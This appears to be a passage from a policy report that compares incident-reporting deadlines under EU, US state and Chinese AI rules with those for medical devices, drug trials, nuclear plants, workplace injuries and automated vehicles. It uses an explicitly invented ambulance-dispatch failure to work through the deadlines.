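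In California, New York and Illinois, the man's death would not change the deadline, because injuries and deaths belong to the same tier.

The Commission's draft sets a two-day deadline for reporting a disruption that may prove permanent, but it doesn't address one that first seemed temporary. Suppose engineers expect to repair a substation within a week, then find on day 6 that they must replace it. If the two days run from the original power cut, the report is already four days late. They could instead run from the discovery, which is fairer if the engineers had good reason for their first estimate. If permanent damage was a real possibility from the start, the report was due by day 2 under the draft.

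A break-in can become dangerous long after it happens, even if the company has contained it. This would be the case if attackers used information from a breach like the one at Hugging Face to disable hospital equipment.

The state laws handle a change of tier better than Article 73 does. Their 24-hour period begins when the developer discovers the danger, so a new period can start months after the ordinary report. The incident must still qualify as a critical safety incident, which usually requires an injury. The developer must warn an appropriate authority but need not tell the office that received its first report. All three states make amended reports optional; under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, a developer "may file" one.

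Article 73 has no separate deadline for rising danger. The provider must assess the risk after reporting an incident, but if it finds that more people could be hurt, no shorter deadline applies until someone is hurt.

The state laws are also unclear about dangers that end quickly. A developer that discovers an imminent risk at noon and switches the model off at three could argue that the incident no longer "poses" a risk, so no warning is due. The better view is that the duty arose at noon, because officials may need to check that the danger has passed.

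### Two clocks in financial regulation

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers the IT security of banks, insurers and other financial firms, sets two deadlines for the initial notification of a major incident. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), a firm must send the notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the firm takes longer than 24 hours to classify the incident, it has four hours from the classification.

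| Time from awareness to classification | Notification due, counted from awareness |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 6 hours |
| 19 hours | 23 hours |
| 23 hours | 24 hours |
| 25 hours | 29 hours |
| 72 hours | 76 hours |

Because of the exception for late classification, the 24-hour clock shortens the deadline only when a firm classifies the incident between 20 and 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A firm that classifies the incident at hour 23 has one hour to file, while a firm that does so at hour 25 has four. The regulation sets no separate deadline for classification, but it requires the initial notification to include the date and time of detection, so a supervisor can ask why the decision took so long.

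The exception is still useful because some incidents look minor for days, and without it a firm could miss a deadline before it had any reason to think one applied. For AI, it would help most with slow harms such as discrimination, where many small effects add up. For deaths, Article 73's fixed limit is safer, provided that a firm counts as "aware" once it learns of the death, even if it hasn't finished investigating.

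An earlier draft of the DORA rules, in Better Regulation's *Time limits for the initial notification and intermediate report and final reports* (2023), counted the 24 hours from "detection". The final regulation counts them from when the firm "has become aware". Software can detect a fault overnight before anyone knows about it, so the change may give firms more time, although the regulation gives no reason for the change.

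DORA requires a fixed series of reports to account for changing facts. The initial notification covers only the most significant information, because the firm is still dealing with the incident. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of that notification, even if nothing has changed, and the firm must update it when normal business resumes. The final report is due within a month.

A firm can also tell its supervisor that an incident has turned out not to be major. Device manufacturers can similarly file a final report stating that an incident proved not to be reportable. Neither Article 73 nor the Commission's draft explains how an AI provider can withdraw or downgrade a report. A simple procedure for doing so would make companies more willing to file early when they are unsure.

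When a deadline falls on a weekend, DORA lets some firms, but not banks or trading venues, file by noon on the next working day. Article 73 has no weekend rule of its own, so general EU law on time limits would apply.

### One incident under three laws

To see how these rules work together, suppose the invented dispatch system fails in September 2028 and again locks the dispatchers out of their override. Assume this counts as a loss of control of a frontier model, so any resulting injury makes it a critical safety incident.

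| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 5 September, 22:00 | A woman having a stroke waits 50 minutes for an ambulance and suffers brain damage. The company's monitor flags the lockout, but nobody reads the alert. |
| Wednesday 6 September, 10:00 | The ambulance service connects her injury with the software. |
| Thursday 7 September, 10:00 | The ambulance service tells the company, whose engineers suspect a fault. |
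| Monday 11 September, 10:00 | The logs show that the lockout probably caused the injury. |
| Tuesday 12 September, 15:00 | Engineers find the same fault in four other cities, where the system is still running. |
| Wednesday 13 September, 10:00 | A company committee formally determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. |
| Monday 18 September | The company learns that the woman died the day before. |

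The deadlines depend on which of these events starts each count.

| Duty | Possible start | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73, immediate report | Causal link reasonably likely, 11 September | 11 September |
| Article 73, outer limit | Ambulance service's awareness, 6 September | 21 September |
| Article 73, outer limit | Company's awareness, 7 September | 22 September |
| SB 53, ordinary report | Company hears of the injury, 7 September | 22 September |
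| SB 53, ordinary report | Probable cause found, 11 September | 26 September |
| SB 53, ordinary report | Formal determination, 13 September | 28 September |
| RAISE Act, ordinary report | Reasonable belief, 11 September | 14 September, 10:00 |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, urgent warning | Danger discovered, 12 September | 13 September, 15:00 |

The EU's fifteen-day tier sets the earliest deadline here. The duty to report immediately applies on 11 September, three days before New York's 72-hour deadline. Even if "immediately" allowed the provider 24 hours, as it does for deployers, the EU report would still be due first. New York could argue that the ambulance service's message on 7 September already supported a reasonable belief, which would move its deadline to 10 September.

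California's ordinary deadline varies by six days depending on what "discovering" means. The unread alert probably does not start any of these periods, because it showed that the override had failed but not that anyone was hurt.

The company might also try to delay the 24-hour warning to 10:00 on 14 September by arguing that it could not discover a danger from a "critical safety incident" until its committee had decided that there was one. That argument should fail, at least in New York, where the company already had enough facts to support a reasonable belief on 11 September. In the EU, the danger in the four other cities does not shorten the deadline.

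If the company has not filed its EU report by the time it learns of the woman's death, the report is a week overdue. If it has filed one, Article 73 does not clearly require it to report the death separately. If she had died on the first night and the company had learned this on 7 September, its suspicion that day would have been enough to require an immediate report, even though the logs did not show the probable cause until four days later.

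## What tiered deadlines achieved for medicines and medical devices

Medical device makers and drug trial sponsors (the companies or institutions responsible for the trials) have worked for years under rules like those AI companies now face. They judge for themselves how serious an event is and whether their product caused it, and these judgments affect how soon they must report it. Researchers and regulators have measured how often reports arrive late and how many are useful. There is much less evidence on whether faster reporting made patients safer.

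| Regime | Ordinary deadline | Faster tiers |
|---|---|---|
| EU medical devices | 15 days | 10 days for a death or unanticipated serious harm to health; 2 days for a serious public health threat |
| US medical devices | 30 days | 5 working days if the danger to public health calls for action |
| US drug trials | 15 days | 7 days for an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction |

US device rules give manufacturers 30 days to report a death, the same limit as for a malfunction that hurt nobody. According to MedTech Dive, a five-day deadline applies instead when a manufacturer must act to prevent "an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health". Because the shorter deadline depends on this risk and not on whether someone died, the design is closer to California's than to the EU's.

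Under the US drug trial rules, the fifteen-day period runs from the sponsor's decision that an event qualifies for reporting, while the seven-day period runs from the day the sponsor first receives the information. A sponsor therefore cannot delay the seven-day deadline by deliberating over a death the drug may have caused. The 24-hour rule in New York and Illinois leaves AI developers more room to delay their deadline this way.

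### How Article 73 departs from its model

Article 87 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the EU's main law on medical devices, is seven years older than the AI Act. Article 73 of the AI Act shares too much of its wording for the overlap to be a coincidence. Both articles require a report "immediately" once the company establishes a causal connection, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. In both, the reporting period "shall take account of the severity of the serious incident", and companies may submit "an initial report that is incomplete". Article 73 uses the term "causal link" in its paragraph on the fifteen-day tier, but its paragraph on deaths, which sets the ten-day tier, uses the device regulation's term, "causal relationship". The drafters probably took the ten-day tier directly from Article 87.

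| | Article 87, medical devices | Article 73, high-risk AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | Other serious incidents, including near misses | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights |
| 10 days | Death or unanticipated serious deterioration in health | Death |
| 2 days | Serious public health threat | Widespread infringement; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
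| Causal connection, ordinary tier | Reasonably possible | Reasonably likely |
| Causal connection, ten-day tier | Suspected | Suspected |
| Whose awareness counts | The manufacturer's | The provider's or, where applicable, the deployer's |
| Company unsure whether it must report | It must report on time | No rule |
| Many similar incidents | Periodic summaries, if the authority agrees | No rule |

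The older text helps to explain the AI Act's puzzling sentence about severity. In Article 87, the sentence begins "As a general rule" and has its own paragraph before all three tiers, so it most naturally introduces them. *Serious Incident Reporting*, by the Czech medicines regulator SÚKL, also introduces its list of device deadlines with a line about severity. If the sentence is only an introduction in the AI Act too, a provider need not report a coma sooner than a broken wrist. But the AI Act's drafters moved it into the paragraph on the fifteen-day tier, so the stricter reading, that the coma must be reported sooner, remains possible.

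Both laws set the same deadlines but apply them to different incidents. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, a device incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to death or serious deterioration in health. Actual harm usually belongs in the ten-day tier, which leaves the fifteen-day tier mainly for near misses. Article 73 does not require near misses to be reported, and it puts actual injuries in the slower, fifteen-day tier.

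The deadline for reporting the triage software error that led to a woman losing her leg depends on which rules apply. If the software counts as a medical device and nobody anticipated such harm, the manufacturer has ten days to report it. If the software falls under Article 73 instead, the provider has fifteen. If a nurse had noticed the error and the woman had kept her leg, the device manufacturer would still have had to report the near miss within fifteen days, but the AI provider would not have had to report anything.

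The two-day tiers differ even more. The device regulation defines a serious public health threat, roughly, as an event that could create an imminent risk of death or serious harm to health and may need prompt action. The two days start when the manufacturer becomes aware of that threat, even if it has known about the original incident for weeks. For example, a manufacturer might report one injury on day 6, then learn on day 20 that forty hospitals are running the same faulty software. If this amounts to a serious public health threat, a new report is due by day 22. Article 73 has no equivalent, because its drafters kept the two-day deadline but applied it to cross-border infringements and irreversible damage to infrastructure instead of imminent danger.

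That choice is why the deadlines differ in the case of 200 people in intensive care in one city. Article 73 allows up to fifteen days to report it, while the device rules would require manufacturers to report unanticipated injuries on that scale within ten days, and probably within two.

Article 87 also helps authorities learn of incidents that a company has not reported. Member states must encourage doctors and patients to report suspected serious incidents, and the authority passes those reports to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer thinks an incident is not serious, it must explain why, and the authority can require a report anyway. Article 73 has no such procedure for disputes over whether an incident is serious.

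### The plan to return to 30 days

The fifteen-day limit for devices may not last. The 2017 regulation cut it from 30 days, according to the consultancy Oriel STAT A MATRIX, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would restore the earlier limit without changing the two faster tiers. In late November 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament would vote on the device revision in December.

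The Commission lists the longer deadline among its measures to reduce administrative work, and it did not carry out an impact assessment for the proposal. The change is easier to defend for devices than it would be for Article 73, because the slow tier for devices consists mostly of events that did not seriously hurt anyone. But it would make classification matter more, because a manufacturer that wrongly treats an injury as a near miss would gain twenty days instead of the current five.

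MedTech Europe (2026), the manufacturers' trade association, argues that the current rules produce redundant reports, because serious incident reports have risen by over 20% while corrective actions, such as recalls, have risen by only 1%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because fifty reports about one faulty pump may need only one recall and may still help an authority see how urgent it is. The figures also don't show whether manufacturers took corrective action sooner, which is the main thing a shorter deadline could achieve.

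The volume of reports is nevertheless a problem. *Cost-savings* (2025), a European Commission staff document published with the proposal, puts the number of serious incidents at about 144,000 a year for medical devices and 5,000 for diagnostic tests. National authorities review them, as do notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify devices. Each review by a notified body costs around €400. The Commission wants notified bodies to review only incidents linked to a corrective action or a serious public health threat, unless an authority asks for their help. It expects this to save €50 million a year, which at €400 each implies about 125,000 fewer reviews.

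The proposal would also change how the AI Act applies to medical AI by moving the device laws to Section B of the Act's Annex I. According to the recital reproduced in CPME's *Proposed amendments to the Commission's Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026), a paper by an association of European doctors, applying both sets of rules could "lead to overlaps of requirements and stifle innovation". For AI that is a medical device, Article 73 currently covers only infringements of fundamental rights, and after the move it would probably not cover even those.

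### Late reports to the FDA

The best data on late reporting come from the United States. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, examined 4,432,548 reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, they compared the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report. The counts below come from BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

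| Type of event | Reports | Received after more than 30 days | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |
| All | 4,432,548 | 600,497 | 13.5% |

The third column counts reports that reached the FDA after the legal deadline, which for all three types is 30 days after the manufacturer learns of the event.

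Another 685,094 reports, about 15%, had missing or invalid dates, so the true shares may be higher. BMJ Group's headline figure of over 1.2 million missed deadlines seems to include these reports. *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025) more accurately describes the total as reports that were late or had unusable dates.

Reports of deaths were late about half as often as reports of malfunctions, although the ordinary limit is the same for both. Manufacturers may therefore prioritize graver events even when the law does not require it, though some of the deaths may have fallen under the five-day rule. However, among reports with valid dates, 22.4% were late for the highest-risk devices, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk ones. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of all late reports, so a few products could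 explain much of that difference.

About two-thirds of the late reports arrived more than 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event. Even a six-month deadline would have left some 400,000 reports late, so the length of the deadline was not the main problem. MedTech Dive quotes one explanation from BD, an infusion pump manufacturer with many late reports. BD said its reports came from a review of 2 million old service records after an inspection in March 2020, not from customer complaints it had held back. If so, BD had the information for up to two years before anyone recognised it as reportable. An AI company with millions of unread logs could easily fail to recognise reportable incidents in the same way.

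In 2021, Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines and ventilators because the foam inside them was breaking down. An investigation by the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and ProPublica, cited by MedTech Dive, found that Philips had collected thousands of reports before it notified the FDA.

Neither the study nor these cases show how well the five-day tier works, because the FDA's public database does not mark which reports fall under it. Everhart and colleagues also could not identify harm caused by late reporting. They recommend warning letters and follow-up enforcement, and want the FDA to require manufacturers to report the date they learned of the event, though manufacturers could misstate it.

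### Deaths filed as injuries or malfunctions

Manufacturers often file patient deaths as injuries or malfunctions, according to MedTech Dive's account of the study. The deadline cannot explain these errors, because all three categories have the same limit under the 30-day rule. Manufacturers may doubt that the device caused the death, fill in the forms carelessly or want to make a product look safer.

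The same mistake would have different consequences under other rules. Under Article 87, a death filed as an unanticipated serious injury stays in the ten-day tier, but one filed as a near miss moves to the fifteen-day tier. Under Article 73, filing a death as an injury extends the deadline from ten days to fifteen and raises the certainty required from suspicion to reasonable likelihood. In California, deaths and injuries share a tier, so the deadline would not change. Separating deaths from injuries adds an opportunity for under-classification, and the distinction affects more under Article 73 than under the device rules.

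### Uninformative reports from drug trials

Sponsors of drug trials, by contrast, send too many expedited reports, and the FDA has tried for years to reduce the number. CTTI (2021), a partnership that works to improve clinical trials, describes the agency's first attempt, a rule issued in September 2010 and effective from March 2011. Under the rule, sponsors should not send an expedited report of a single case if there is little reason to believe that the drug caused it. Guidance followed in December 2012.

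FDA staff then examined a random sample of 160 expedited reports from 2015. According to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, 86% were uninformative or did not meet the FDA's criteria. The agency's Jonathan Jarow and colleagues published the analysis in 2016 as *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*. Given the sample size, the share of informative reports could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 20%. The reports went to the FDA's cancer office, according to Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*, so the share may differ in trials with healthier patients.

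In cancer trials, it is especially hard to judge whether the drug caused an event because many participants are already very ill. In *Assessing an ASCO Decision Aid for Improving the Accuracy and Attribution*, Byatt, Mileham and colleagues trace part of the excess reports to the doctors who run the trials. They often classify events as serious when they are not, or wrongly attribute them to the drug, and sponsors pass the errors on. AI deployers could similarly send providers reports that overstate an incident's severity or wrongly attribute it to the AI system.

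Even careful judgement can produce mostly false alarms when real cases are rare. In a hypothetical trial, 1,000 patients suffer serious medical events, 20 of them caused by the drug. Doctors judge the cause correctly nine times out of ten, so they identify 18 of the 20 real reactions but also blame the drug for 98 of the other 980 events. Only 18 of their 116 reports, about 16%, concern a real reaction. Halving the doctors' error rate would raise that share to just 28%, so better training alone may not solve the problem.

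Comparing groups of patients can be more useful than examining single cases. One heart attack in a trial of elderly people is little evidence about the drug, but twelve in the treated group and two in the untreated group are much more informative. Gathering enough cases to compare takes time, so this method suits periodic analysis better than a seven-day or fifteen-day report on each patient.

The agency's later measures aimed to explain the rules and make reports easier to process, but did not change the deadlines. RAPS mentions a further draft guidance on safety assessment. According to Oncology Practice Management, the FDA also planned to receive these reports digitally, which would help it detect real signals and identify uninformative reports. An FDA official co-authored the work on the decision aid for doctors.

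An 86% share of poor reports, or about six for each informative one, does not prove that the fast tier is too wide. The invented figures in the earlier model would justify fifteen false alarms for each emergency. But that model counted the burden of each report only once. Sponsors must send expedited reports to the participating investigators as well as to the FDA, so a single poor report can take up the time of doctors at many hospitals.

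### What carries over to AI

Medical regulators start with categories that most people can recognise. A death is usually clear, and doctors have long experience of judging whether a patient has seriously deteriorated. Article 73 extends the same tiered structure to harm to property, the environment and fundamental rights, where companies have no comparable experience. They are likely to misclassify incidents there more often than in medicine, at least at first.

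Causation will be easier to judge for some AI incidents. A provider that has kept the inputs and the exact version of its model can rerun the case and see whether the error recurs, whereas a drug company can't repeat a patient's illness without the drug. But a rerun shows only that the software failed. The provider still needs a doctor's opinion to decide whether a patient with sepsis would have kept her leg if the software had worked, and it will face the same uncertainty as a device manufacturer. *Medical Devices*, from the Croatian regulator HALMED, lists relevant factors that would suit such a case well, including medical plausibility, the views of healthcare professionals and evidence of similar earlier incidents.

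Article 73 omits two parts of the device rules that would be useful for AI. Periodic summaries would let a provider report a common, well-understood fault without filing hundreds of separate forms. Trend reporting, which the device rules require for certain less serious events, could reveal a pattern such as Grok's fake images.

European device regulators also have more experience than AI authorities. They handle about 400 serious incidents a day, while Article 73 very probably binds no provider yet. Missing dates weaken the American device data, but AI authorities can avoid this problem from the start. The Commission's draft form already asks for the relevant dates, and if authorities reject forms that leave them blank, they will be able to measure how late the reports are.

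## Tiers set by observable events in nuclear, workplace, vehicle and cyber rules

Some industries require a report when a specific event occurs, such as an automatic reactor shutdown, a hospital admission or an air bag inflating. These triggers involve much less judgement than medical reporting does, and an inspector can later check them against a record.

### Nuclear reports within one, four and eight hours

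US nuclear plants have the most detailed system of this kind. They report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), usually over a dedicated telephone line, and the deadline depends on what happened at the plant. The examples below come from eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, the online text of the federal regulation as of July 2026.

| Deadline | Examples of triggers |
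|---|---|
| 1 hour | The plant declares an emergency; operators depart from the plant's technical specifications, as the rules allow in an emergency |
| 4 hours | The protection system shuts down a running reactor; emergency cooling water enters the reactor; the company plans a news release about a safety event |
| 8 hours | A radioactively contaminated person goes to an outside hospital for treatment; the plant loses much of its ability to assess an emergency; its main safety barriers are seriously degraded |

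Plants must report "as soon as practical", so the hours are outer limits. Except for declared emergencies, the periods start when the event occurs rather than when the company becomes aware of it. This is reasonable for a reactor because trained staff watch it day and night.

Nearly all the triggers in the two faster tiers are physical events or deliberate acts. Vaguer triggers, such as "seriously degraded" safety barriers, are in the eight-hour tier, which gives the company more time to decide whether they have been met. The planned news release is a particularly useful trigger because a company can hardly deny knowing about an event it was preparing to announce. According to NRC guidance, the agency requires these immediate reports because it may need to act at once to protect the public or may need accurate information to respond to public concern.

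Observable triggers also pick up harmless events, so the rule has exceptions. A plant does not have to report that a safety system started as part of a planned test. The failure of a single component is usually exempt if a backup in the same system was working. NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) amended the rule to stop requiring reports of events with little or no safety significance. The newer Part 53 reactor rules, also in eCFR, keep the same three deadlines.

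### From an instrument reading to an emergency call

For emergencies, the company and the authorities settle most of the classification in advance. Appendix E to the NRC's licensing rules establishes four emergency classes. Each plant has a list of "emergency action levels", the instrument readings and other conditions that place an event in a class. The company discusses the initial list with state and local authorities, and the NRC approves it.

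Once the instruments show that the plant has passed an action level, operators have 15 minutes to declare the emergency. They then have 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. The nuclear industry's standard scheme, known as NEI 99-01, includes these action levels for a loss of the electricity that runs emergency equipment:

| Emergency class | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Unusual event | No power from outside the plant for 15 minutes |
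| Alert | Only one source of power left for 15 minutes |
| Site area emergency | No power from any source for 15 minutes |
| General emergency | No power from any source, and either it is unlikely to return within a set number of hours or instruments show that the core is not cooling properly |

Suppose a storm cuts the power lines to a plant at 02:00. The reactor shuts down automatically, and two diesel generators start up to power the emergency equipment. If the lines came back after five minutes, the plant would not have to declare an emergency under this scheme, but it would still have to report the shutdown by 06:00.

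Instead, the lines stay down. At 02:15 the meters have shown no outside supply for 15 minutes, and at 02:16 the shift manager declares an unusual event. The plant must notify state and local authorities by 02:31. It must notify the NRC immediately after that, and by 03:16 at the latest.

One of the generators fails at 03:00, leaving a single source of power. The shift manager declares an alert at 03:16. The plant must report the change of class immediately and start sending reactor data to the NRC electronically by 04:16.

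Engineers had considered the chance of injury years earlier, when they decided which losses of power should count as emergencies, so nobody in the control room had to estimate it. The authorities therefore receive a warning before any injury, whereas California's 24-hour rule usually requires that someone be hurt first.

The nuclear rule also deals with changing facts better than the AI laws do. During an event, the plant must immediately report worsening conditions, any change in emergency class and the end of the emergency.

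The shift manager still has to use some judgement. In this example, the manager may have to predict when power will return in order to declare a general emergency. The standard scheme also lets the manager declare any class for a condition that is not on the list, so the plant can respond to unforeseen events.

This speed depends on preparation that AI companies mostly lack. Nuclear plants rehearse emergencies, and the NRC has long tracked how often their staff classify events correctly and on time, in both drills and real events. The NRC also keeps inspectors at each operating plant, which makes a shutdown harder to hide.

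### Deaths and severe injuries at work

US employers must report a worker's death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within eight hours, and an in-patient hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours. If an employer does not learn of the event right away, the deadline runs from when someone tells the employer or one of its agents.

A hospital stay counts only if the hospital formally admits the worker for treatment, so a night under observation does not count. An admission is reportable only if it happens within 24 hours of the accident, and a death only if it happens within 30 days. If a worker is admitted on the day of an accident and dies on day 12, the death starts a new eight-hour reporting period. Article 73 does not make clear which deadline applies in the same situation.

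Precise definitions did not ensure that employers reported injuries. The 24-hour tier took effect in January 2015, and employers reported 10,388 severe injuries in the first year. In a 2016 review, OSHA estimated, based partly on the number of workers' compensation claims, that employers may have failed to report half or more of such injuries, which would put the true total above 20,000. The Labor Department's inspector general repeated the estimate in 2018 and criticised OSHA for giving its staff too little guidance on finding unreported cases.

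Confusion over the tiers can explain only a little of this gap, because an amputation is easy to recognise. OSHA suspected that many smaller employers did not know they had to report. Others may have decided that reporting would make an inspection more likely. The estimate is rough, but it shows that even events that are easy to check can go unchecked.

### Crashes involving automated vehicles

The vehicle rules are the closest precedent for AI, because many of the products they cover are AI systems. In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, first ordered companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance,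 which can steer and brake while the driver watches the road.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital for treatment, a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or an inflated air bag | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000, and some smaller crashes | 15th of the following month | No report |

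A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The company doesn't have to decide whether the system was at fault, which is the slowest question to answer under Article 73. An allegation in a news story or a customer's complaint is enough to start the reporting period, even if the company hasn't verified it. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it wants reports while the evidence is fresh and that an objective definition of a crash limits "subjective judgment calls".

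The slower tier's monthly deadline is less sensible, because the time allowed depends on when in the month a company hears of a crash. A company that hears of a minor crash on 1 March has 45 days to report it, while one that hears on 31 March has 15. A fixed number of days would give both the same time, though a monthly date is easier to administer.

### Why the one-day deadline became five days

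The 2021 order originally set a one-day deadline for every kind of crash now in the five-day tier, although NHTSA soon proposed five days for crashes involving only a tow-away or an air bag. NHTSA (2021) said it required one-day reports to get prompt notice of crashes that might need immediate follow-up. In 2025 it extended the deadline to five days for deaths, hospital cases and collisions with vulnerable road users as well.

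NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) gives the reasons. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, yet the agency often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly after particularly noteworthy crashes. Some companies had complained that the one-day limit made inaccurate reports more likely.

This is good evidence that a fast tier achieves little if the authority responds slowly, but weaker evidence against fast deadlines in general, because NHTSA could have chosen to respond faster. The agency also relies on companies to voluntarily report the worst crashes early, which the order does not require, so a company with something to hide could wait until day five.

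The change has also made the tiers less useful for sorting reports by urgency. A death and an air bag deployment now have the same deadline, so NHTSA must pick out the urgent cases itself. It expects about 6,500 five-day reports a year, or 18 a day, and estimates that each takes a company two hours to prepare.

NHTSA estimates that companies will have to update about 9% of their five-day reports on Level 2 crashes and 4% of those on automated driving crashes. These figures do not measure overall accuracy, because companies have to update only certain facts. But they suggest that a company can describe a crash fairly reliably within five days when it does not also have to explain the cause.

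In May 2026, NHTSA declined to extend the reporting deadline to five business days. It also refused to require reports of near misses, because this would increase the burden on companies. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

### Late and missing crash reports

In August 2025 NHTSA began examining why Tesla had submitted reports "several months or more" after the crashes (Claims Journal, 2025). Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. The following month, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) listed about 120 reports with potentially concerning delays. In the same request, NHTSA asked about crashes that customers had described in complaints and claims but Tesla might never have reported.

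The letter opened an inquiry and did not find that Tesla had broken the rules. NHTSA could see how long after each crash the report came, but the deadline runs from when the company received notice, so the agency first asked when Tesla had learned of each crash. For some reports, Tesla had listed its source as "Internal Data Process Review", which doesn't show how long the data had been available. The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series.

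A company can also meet its deadline and still leave the authority uninformed for weeks if it learns of the incident late. In early 2024, drivers using Ford's BlueCruise assistance system were involved in fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, says Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash a month afterwards, when the board's investigators called. Ford then filed a report.

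The car in Philadelphia had started an automatic emergency call about two seconds after the impact. One of Ford's data programmes recorded the call, including the fact that the air bags had inflated. But the transmission did not show whether the assistance system was on, so Ford could not tell from this data whether the crash was reportable.

NTSB (2026) recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturers automatically of reportable crashes. The NTSB warned that important crash information never reaches regulators when manufacturers don't know about the crashes. Consumer Reports proposed requiring any manufacturer whose technology can identify crashes to do so. NHTSA kept its definition of notice and replied that the definition already covers information from any source. That reply doesn't address the main complaint that a manufacturer can avoid receiving the information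 at all.

Companies can misreport even simple facts. NHTSA says that under earlier versions of the order, some companies classified Level 2 systems as automated driving, and vice versa. The classification matters because companies must report a crash that leads only to a tow-away or property damage if it involves automated driving, but not if it involves Level 2 assistance.

### China's hourly limits

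China's rules for reporting cybersecurity incidents combine measurable thresholds with much shorter deadlines. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November. Prompt reports are meant to help contain incidents before the harm spreads, according to an agency official interviewed in Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025).

Under the translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an organisation that runs a network must grade an incident as soon as it becomes aware of it. It must report incidents in the three most serious grades, within a time limit that depends on the kind of organisation:

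| Organisation or system affected | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure | 1 hour |
| Central government agencies and their affiliates | 2 hours |
| Other network operators | 4 hours |

Severity does not change an operator's deadline for reporting a cybersecurity incident in China, although Clifford Chance's *China released the Administrative Measures on the Reporting of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) describes the reporting requirements as dependent on severity. Severity does affect whether the operator must report and how fast officials pass the report upwards. For the two highest grades of incident at critical infrastructure, the authority that receives the report has half an hour to alert the national agencies.

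This arrangement is easier to apply in an emergency because an operator already knows whether it runs critical infrastructure. It only has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report, without also choosing between a fast and a slow tier.

Measurable thresholds help with that decision. The final grading guide uses listed examples. A draft from December 2023, *网络安全事件分级指南*, gives an idea of what they look like, though the final numbers may differ. In the draft, an incident would normally fall in the highest grade if it met any one of several conditions, including:

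- critical infrastructure is completely out of service for more than six hours
- more than 10 million people lose water, power, heating or transport
- personal data on more than 100 million people leaks
- direct losses exceed 100 million yuan
- attackers tamper with an important website or platform, and the harmful content they post gets more than a million views or 100,000 reposts

Thresholds like these can be hard to apply in the first hour, though they are easy to check afterwards. Nobody knows at the start of an outage whether it will last six hours, and counting the people in a stolen database can take weeks. The measures partly solve this by letting an operator send the basic facts first and the causes, effects and outlook within another 24 hours. A full analysis is due within 30 days of the incident's resolution. Besides its numerical thresholds, the draft guide had an open category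 for other exceptionally serious threats.

The measures already cover some AI failures because they apply to software faults as well as attacks. If a faulty AI system brought down a hospital network, the hospital might have to report it. The hospital's contracts must also require outside cybersecurity and maintenance firms to tell it about incidents. Penalties are heavier if a late or false report leads to serious harm, while an operator that took proper precautions and reported on time may escape punishment. There seem to be no public figures on compliance comparable to the American ones.

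### Which AI events could start a clock

Some AI events leave records as clear as those of a reactor shutdown. The examples below are illustrative and include suggested records that an inspector could use to check them.

| Event | Record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff cannot stop or override a system for more than five minutes while it is in use | Override logs; staff notes | Covers only controls that somebody thought to list |
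| An AI agent enters a computer system outside its authorised list | Access logs at both organisations | Needs a precise list |
| Someone without permission copies a model's weights | Storage and network logs | A thief using a valid account may look like an employee |
| A company withdraws a model for safety reasons | Release records; users' experience | May discourage a company from withdrawing it |
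| A company warns the police or plans a public statement about an incident | The message or draft | Comes only after the company has decided to act |

In the invented dispatch failure of September 2028, the 24-hour warning was not due until 13 September, more than a week after the lockout began. Under the override trigger, the lockout itself would have started a 24-hour clock, and a report would have been due on the night of 6 September even if no patient had been harmed. The company would have needed someone to read its alerts at night, which is reasonable for an ambulance system but a heavy demand on a small firm selling office software.

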